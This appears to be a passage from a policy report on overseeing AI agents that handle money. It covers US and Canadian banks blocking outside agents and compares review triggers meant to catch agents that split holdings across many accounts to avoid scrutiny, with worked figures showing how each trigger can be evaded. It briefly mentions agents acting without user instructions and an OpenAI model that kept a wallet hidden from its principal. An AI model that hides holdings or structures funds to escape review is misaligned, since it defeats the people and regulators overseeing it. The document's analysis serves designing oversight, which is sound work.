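US banks have tried something close to refusing unregistered agents. By 22 October 2026, Morgan Stanley had joined JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab in blocking outside agents. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its systems, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Axios had reported that some agents appeared to act without instructions from users, but there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

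Canada's largest banks took similar steps that month. etailment's *Kanadische Banken sperren KI-Agenten* reports that Royal Bank of Canada told customers on 27 October that it was blocking outside personal agents from its online banking. TD said it would keep its block until the necessary safeguards, permissions and controls were in place.

These banks are blocking agents that log in as customers, whoever the agents belong to. They have no common register, so they cannot admit only registered agents. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* describes the blocks as lasting until the industry has a secure way to verify agents.

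It is unclear how many agents get through. According to Business Today, banks cannot reliably tell a customer's authorised agent from a malicious bot, but an industry source quoted by Gulf News said that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' passwords. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, gets a daily count of blocked attempts. He says in Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls as AI agents become harder to* that the count is low because customers aren't using agents this way. He may be right, but the count cannot include agents that Schwab mistook for customers.

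Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. The National Law Review cites an estimate that banks could lose $47 billion a year if agents moved customers' money from checking accounts, which pay about 0.1% interest, to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. A bank might therefore prefer to block even a registered agent that follows its customer's instructions perfectly.

Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy, which would tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. If banks use this signal to block agents, they will undermine registration, because honest agents will lose access by sending it while dishonest ones keep posing as customers. Agents and their principals need to gain something from registering, such as permission to make payments that unregistered agents cannot make.

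According to etailment, Walmart planned to open agent profiles with spending limits for ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Muse from November 2026, and Mastercard was testing agent payments with signed receipts. Neither system requires the agent to have the customer's password. A reviewer would still need to know which profiles belong together, because eighteen profiles with a $9,000 limit each would let Dana's agents spend $162,000 in total.

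Several banks that block payments by agents still let customers share their balances with approved outside tools. An agent with this access could tell Dana which transfers to make, and she could make them herself. If she always followed its advice, the agent would in effect decide how to use her money, but the bank would see only Dana logging in.

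## Designing review triggers that splitting does not escape

After deciding which agents count as one, a rule-maker still has to choose what triggers a review. The obvious option is to replace the threshold on each account with one on each controller's total. The rule-maker could also pick accounts at random, look at a longer period, count accounts, or treat hiding an account as a reason for review. We can test each of these rules on the agent from the earlier examples, which has spread $1,000,000 over 101 accounts of about $9,901 each.

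### A threshold for each controller

The reviewer has to link only two of the 101 accounts if the threshold is $10,000 per controller, but 51 if it is $500,000, because 50 accounts hold only about $495,050. The next table also shows how many links the reviewer needs if the agent divides the same money among 1,001 accounts of about $999.

| Threshold per controller | Accounts to link out of 101 | Accounts to link out of 1,001 |
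|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2 | 11 |
| $100,000 | 11 | 101 |
| $500,000 | 51 | 501 |
| $900,000 | 91 | 901 |

The share of accounts the reviewer must link is roughly the threshold divided by the agent's total holdings, so it is about half at $500,000. Finer splitting hardly changes that share but increases the number of links needed. This matters most if each link takes separate work, and much less if one clue, such as a shared computing bill, exposes the whole group.

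If the reviewer found only 25 of the 101 accounts, as in the earlier comparison with BestMixer, their combined holdings would trigger a review at a threshold of $10,000 or $100,000 but would reach only half of a $500,000 threshold.

A low threshold can therefore work despite poor attribution, but it also makes mistaken links more harmful. If the reviewer wrongly links two strangers with $6,000 each, both face a review with a $10,000 threshold, but not with a $500,000 one. A low threshold also leads to reviews of many honest principals whom the reviewer has linked correctly. There is little research on where to set the threshold. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, says that researchers still need models to identify when agents' activity turns from a contained risk into a systemic one.

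The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) considered lowering some thresholds for customer checks. Under EU law, firms must generally check a customer who makes a one-off transaction of €10,000 or more, and cryptocurrency firms must do so from €1,000. In its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships* (2026), AMLA decided against adding further low thresholds because firms would bear significant costs immediately and the benefits were uncertain. AMLA relied on judgement because it had no figures for the costs or the benefits.

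### Random review in proportion to size

A reviewer could instead pick accounts at random, with each account's chance of selection proportional to its balance. Auditors do something similar when they sample individual dollars from a company's books and examine the entry that contains each one.

Suppose the reviewer expects to carry out one review a year for every $1,000,000 held. An agent that keeps its $1,000,000 in one account is certain to face a review. If it splits the money equally among 101 accounts, each has about a 0.99% chance of being reviewed, and the expected number of reviews is still one.

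However, the agent now has some chance of escaping review altogether. If the reviewer draws separately for each account, the chance of missing all 101 is (1 − 1/101)^101, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one review falls from 100% to about 63%. Most of that fall comes from the first few accounts. The chance is 75% with two accounts and 65% with ten, and splitting into thousands would not push it below 63%.

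*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) proved a related result about Bitcoin miners, who compete for a reward by contributing computing power. If miners care only about their average reward, sharing a fixed reward in proportion to computing power is the only rule that treats miners alike, pays out the whole reward, and ensures that no miner gains by posing as several and no group gains by pooling its power and dividing the proceeds proportionally.

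The same logic applies to reviews, but the incentives are reversed because an agent wants fewer reviews and a miner wants more reward. If the expected number of reviews rose with the square of the balance, splitting into 101 accounts would cut it from one to about 0.01. If it rose with the square root, splitting would raise it to about ten. That would deter splitting, but it would also mean more reviews for anyone with several small accounts and encourage agents to pool their money. Ten agents with $100,000 each would expect 3.2 reviews between them, or just one if they shared an account. Only a proportional rule keeps the expected number the same whether agents split their money or pool it.

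Random review is weak because each review may cover only $9,901. Even if the reviewer always froze the account it examined, the agent would lose about $9,901 on average. Splitting also costs $15,050 in accounts and weaker control, which brings the total to about $25,000. The agent expected to lose $50,000 from a review of its undivided holdings, so splitting would still save money. But splitting would cost more than it saved if more than about one review in 40 led to all the other accounts and the agent then lost everything, so random review can work even with tracing methods that usually fail.

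Many honest users would each bear a small burden. A million shopping agents with $2,000 each would face 2,000 reviews a year in total, a 0.2% chance for each agent. Firms would have to give the reviewer all their agents' balances, and any accounts missing from those lists would escape review. ciferi's *What is monetary unit sampling?*, an audit vendor's guide, gives the same warning about items missing from a company's ledger.

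### Rolling time windows

A rolling window covers a fixed period, such as the last 30 days, and moves forward every day. An agent cannot escape it by emptying its accounts on 31 December or waiting until tomorrow to make the next deposit.

If a rule required a review of any agent that received $10,000 or more in any 30 days, the agent in the earlier example, which took in and spent $9,000 a day, could receive only about $122,000 a year without a review, instead of almost $3.3 million. It could still accumulate a large sum over many years, and software may wait longer than a person would.

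AMLA's February draft used a rolling month as a factor in deciding whether transactions are linked in currency exchange, money transfers and certain cryptocurrency services. During the consultation, GDF (2026), a cryptocurrency industry group, questioned whether a rolling month was proportionate for firms that process many transactions. AMLA finalised its standards on 1 October 2026 and sent them to the European Commission for adoption, according to the National Law Review's *EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority Finalises Three Technical Standards on AML/CFT Requirements*.

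Those firms have to keep the records and repeat the calculation. Among principals, ordinary businesses with a steady turnover are burdened most. A shop whose agent takes in $12,000 a month would always be over a $10,000 limit, so the rule would need to let one satisfactory review cover the following year.

Adding up holdings over a window of time can also count the same money twice. Suppose an agent moves its only $6,000 from one wallet to another during a month. If the reviewer adds each wallet's highest balance for that month, the total is $12,000, which the agent never had. The reviewer should instead add the wallets' balances at each moment and use the highest total, but can do this only if every firm supplies the times of its transactions.

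### Counting accounts and sub-agents

A count-based trigger sets off a review when one controller has more than, say, 20 accounts or sub-agents, whatever they hold. Splitting into more accounts makes the agent easier to notice. If the rule-maker also keeps the $10,000 threshold on each account, a controller can hold just under $200,000 without a review. To avoid a review, the agent with $1,000,000 would have to look like at least six controllers.

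AMLA's draft also uses a count. For the same kinds of service, three or more transactions in any 12 months are a sign that the customer has a lasting relationship with the firm. If the firm concludes that such a relationship exists, it must check the customer even if every transaction was small.

A count depends on attribution as much as a total does. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a paper on reputation in markets for AI agents, points out that one economic entity may run several agents at once if identities are easy to create. If it runs 101 agents under 101 names, the count for each name is one. It is also unclear what to count, because one account may host several agents with different permissions, as *Agent-to-Agent Finance* notes. A limit on the number of accounts would miss a hundred sub-agents sharing a single account.

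Count-based triggers also catch people who have many wallets or agents for good reasons. *AESP* (2026) describes a payment system that gives agents separate addresses for different contexts, so that outsiders cannot link a principal's payments by address. The average Moltbook principal, with about 88 agents, would also be far over a limit of 20. Raising the limit to 200 would exempt both that principal and the agent with 101 accounts.

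### Undisclosed thresholds

An agent cannot stay just below a threshold it does not know. It could still keep every balance very low, or estimate the threshold by seeing which of its accounts are reviewed. An employee might also leak the threshold.

The reviewer can reduce these problems by drawing a new secret threshold for each account. If each threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between $5,000 and $15,000, an account with $9,901 has a 49% chance of a review, so the agent should expect about 50 reviews. To rule out any review, it would need 201 accounts with less than $5,000 in each.

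If the draws instead range from zero to $1,000,000, each account has a 0.99% chance of review, the same as under size-proportional review. The reviewer could therefore publish the odds and keep only the draws secret. That seems better than a fixed secret threshold, because there is no fixed threshold to leak and honest principals know how likely a review is.

If the threshold is fixed and secret, account holders cannot predict whether an ordinary payment will trigger a review, or check that the reviewer treats everyone alike. This is tolerable if a review is just a short enquiry, but much less so if it begins with a frozen account.

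A rule-maker could also publish the relevant factors without a formula for combining them. AMLA's draft largely does this for linked transactions. Firms must consider whether customers are relatives or business partners, act together, use the same device or network address, or pay for the same purchase, but none of these is decisive alone. AMLA rejected detailed rules for each sector partly because such rules might make circumvention easier.

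That flexibility also creates difficulties for firms. The European Banking Federation's *EBF feedback on the AMLA Draft Regulatory Technical Standard on business relationships* (2026) complained of significant legal and operational uncertainty, and asked for the criteria to be risk indicators rather than automatic triggers. Legal 500's *AMLA Finalises Three Regulatory Technical Standards* (2026) says the final standards leave each firm to justify its own decisions. Such a firm may well review too many customers to protect itself.

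### Declaring all holdings

A declaration duty would require principals to list every account their agents control. It could also require developers to list the accounts that agents opened through their services. If both told the truth, the reviewer could add up holdings at a hundred firms without having to trace the accounts.

A principal could deliberately leave some of the agent's accounts off the list, as people can with foreign bank accounts. The list would also miss any wallet that the agent has kept secret from the principal, such as the one OpenAI's model used for its test tokens.

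*Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) models a tax authority that audits firms differently according to the type of activity they report. In the paper's example, firms that report a specially treated activity, such as research, can avoid an audit by declaring less profit than other firms must. An ordinary firm can then call its work research and declare only that lower amount. The paper shows that relying on such labels without checking them can work worse than ignoring them.

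An asset review could have the same problem. If declared payroll agents could hold $100,000 before a review and other agents only $10,000, an agent with something to hide would have a strong reason to falsely declare itself a payroll agent.

The model's solution is to check the label wherever the firm would otherwise gain by lying about it. This check is cheaper than a full audit, which follows only if the label is false. A reviewer of agents could similarly compare the principal's list of accounts with the developer's and investigate when they differ. The comparison would not catch an account missing from both lists.

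Hämäläinen and colleagues also show why the authority need not audit everyone. If the penalty is four times the tax evaded, a one-in-four chance of an audit is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But this assumes audits always find the missing money. If a reviewer found an agent's hidden accounts only a quarter of the time, the same penalty would deter hiding only if the reviewer checked every declaration.

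Frequent declarations are expensive for principals and the firms that collect them. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) reports that on 17 November FinCEN proposed relaxing its rules so that banks would not have to collect ownership details again each time an existing company customer opened another account. An exemption like this would be risky if it covered agents, which can open a hundred accounts in the time a company takes to open one. A list that the agent's software updated automatically would cost less than a new form for each account, though a small shop might need help setting it up.

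### Concealment as a ground for review

A rule could also make hiding a holding grounds for a review, whatever its value, much as the offence of structuring applies to any amount. Making each part smaller would then no longer help the agent, because a single hidden wallet with $500 in it could lead to a review of everything. The reviewer would need to find one such wallet instead of linking 51.

The trigger should depend on what the agent or its principal did, since motives are hard to establish. Actions that could trigger a review include leaving an account off a required declaration, giving a false name for its controller, or telling sub-agents to stay below the threshold. The OpenAI model's failure to mention its wallet would then justify a review even if the model had thought the tokens too trivial to report. A penalty should require more proof than a review.

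This rule does nothing about concealment that nobody notices. It could also punish people for protecting their privacy, unless it distinguishes between hiding money from the public and hiding it from the reviewer. The separate addresses in *AESP* look unrelated to an outsider, at least until the money returns to a common vault. If the principal has declared them all to the reviewer, using them should not count as concealment.

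| Trigger | Evasion it stops | Evasion it leaves | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total per controller | Dividing money among accounts that the reviewer can link | Hiding the links | Firms that trace accounts; people they link by mistake |
| Random review by size | Keeping each account below a cut-off | Limiting each review to one small account | All account holders, but seldom |
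| Rolling window | Emptying accounts before a check; waiting a day | Accumulating money slowly | Businesses with steady turnover; firms that keep the records |
| Number of accounts or sub-agents | Ever finer splitting | Using many names | People with many wallets or agents |
| Undisclosed threshold | Staying just below the limit | Staying far below it; testing for it | Principals who cannot predict a review |
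| Declaration duty | Using firms that do not share records | Leaving accounts out | Principals and developers |
| Concealment | Hiding accounts too small to matter alone | Concealment that nobody notices | People with innocent reasons for secrecy |

Some of these rules work much better together. A duty to declare makes concealment easier to define. Random review can find an undeclared account, provided the firm that holds it reports its balance. The reviewer can then treat that account as concealment and look for others.

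### Ordinary users and swamped reviewers

All these triggers would apply to some people who have done nothing wrong. The Electronic Money Association (2026) objected that AMLA's draft might cover small one-off customers merely because they had registered online. A similar criterion for agents would cover almost all of them, since most use services that require registration.

Graduated consequences are a partial answer. The reviewer could start with a short automatic question, then limit large payments out of the account, and freeze it only if the principal gave no satisfactory explanation. In the earlier example, a good test flagged 1,089 wallets, of which 999 belonged to innocent holders and 90 to the agent. If the holders of 900 innocent wallets explained themselves at once and the agent could not explain any of its own, only 189 wallets would need a full check, which would take 378 hours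 instead of 2,178.

That assumes an honest explanation is easy to tell from a false one. A language model can write 90 plausible stories for very little money, so the reviewer should ask for something it can check with a third party, such as a supplier's invoice. For each payment, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes keeping a record of the agent's instructions, its budget, the seller and proof of delivery. A principal with these records could answer quickly, but one who let an agent shop without keeping any might look guilty.

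A reviewer without time to check all 1,089 flagged wallets could still check a random sample. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) studies people who may lie to get over a threshold for some benefit, and an auditor who cannot check them all. In that setting, the best policy is to check every suspicious report with equal probability and skip those that must be true. If the reviewer checked 200 of the flagged wallets at random, each would have an 18% chance of being picked. The reviewer would almost certainly pick at least one of the agent's 90, and could try to trace the rest from there. But if the test had flagged only three of the agent's wallets, the reviewer would miss all three more than half the time.

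FinCEN acknowledged in April 2026 that a financial institution cannot detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. FinCEN proposed that institutions direct more attention to higher-risk customers. For AI agents, that could mean more frequent checks on those that can start sub-agents or open accounts without approval.

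### Privacy and access to banking

Privacy is harder to protect through graduated consequences, because even the mildest review requires someone to look at the customer's records. GDF argued that firms should never link transactions based on a shared network address or device without at least one other sign. This would particularly help agents' principals, since unrelated agents may run on the same cloud service. AMLA's draft also doesn't require firms to collect new information solely to look for links. That protects customers, but a firm that sees only its own records will miss accounts elsewhere.

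A right to explain can make the loss of privacy worse, because a principal may have to reveal medical bills or business plans to show why an agent has several wallets. An independent reviewer who reported only the conclusion to the bank would limit what the bank learns, though the principal would still have to trust the reviewer.

Losing access to banking is the most serious risk for an honest user. Mondaq's *AMLA Publishes Draft Guidelines On Ongoing Monitoring Under Article 26(5) AMLR* describes a June 2026 proposal that would let a firm impose temporary restrictions before it drops a customer who has not supplied updated information. A similar step for agents could block large transfers but let wages and rent go through. Even so, a shop that could not pay its main supplier for two weeks might not survive.

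Milder treatment also gives a dishonest agent time. If the reviewer asks about one account, the agent learns that the reviewer has noticed something and can empty the other 100 before anyone finds them. The reviewer could restrict every account that might be connected before asking, but some of those accounts would belong to unrelated owners.

A right to explain also won't always work in practice, because suspicious activity reports are confidential and a US bank may be unable to tell a customer what it suspects. Review procedures can't help a customer whose bank decides that reviewing agents costs too much and blocks them all. To prevent that, a rule-maker would have to either limit the bank's freedom to refuse agents or pay for some of the reviews.
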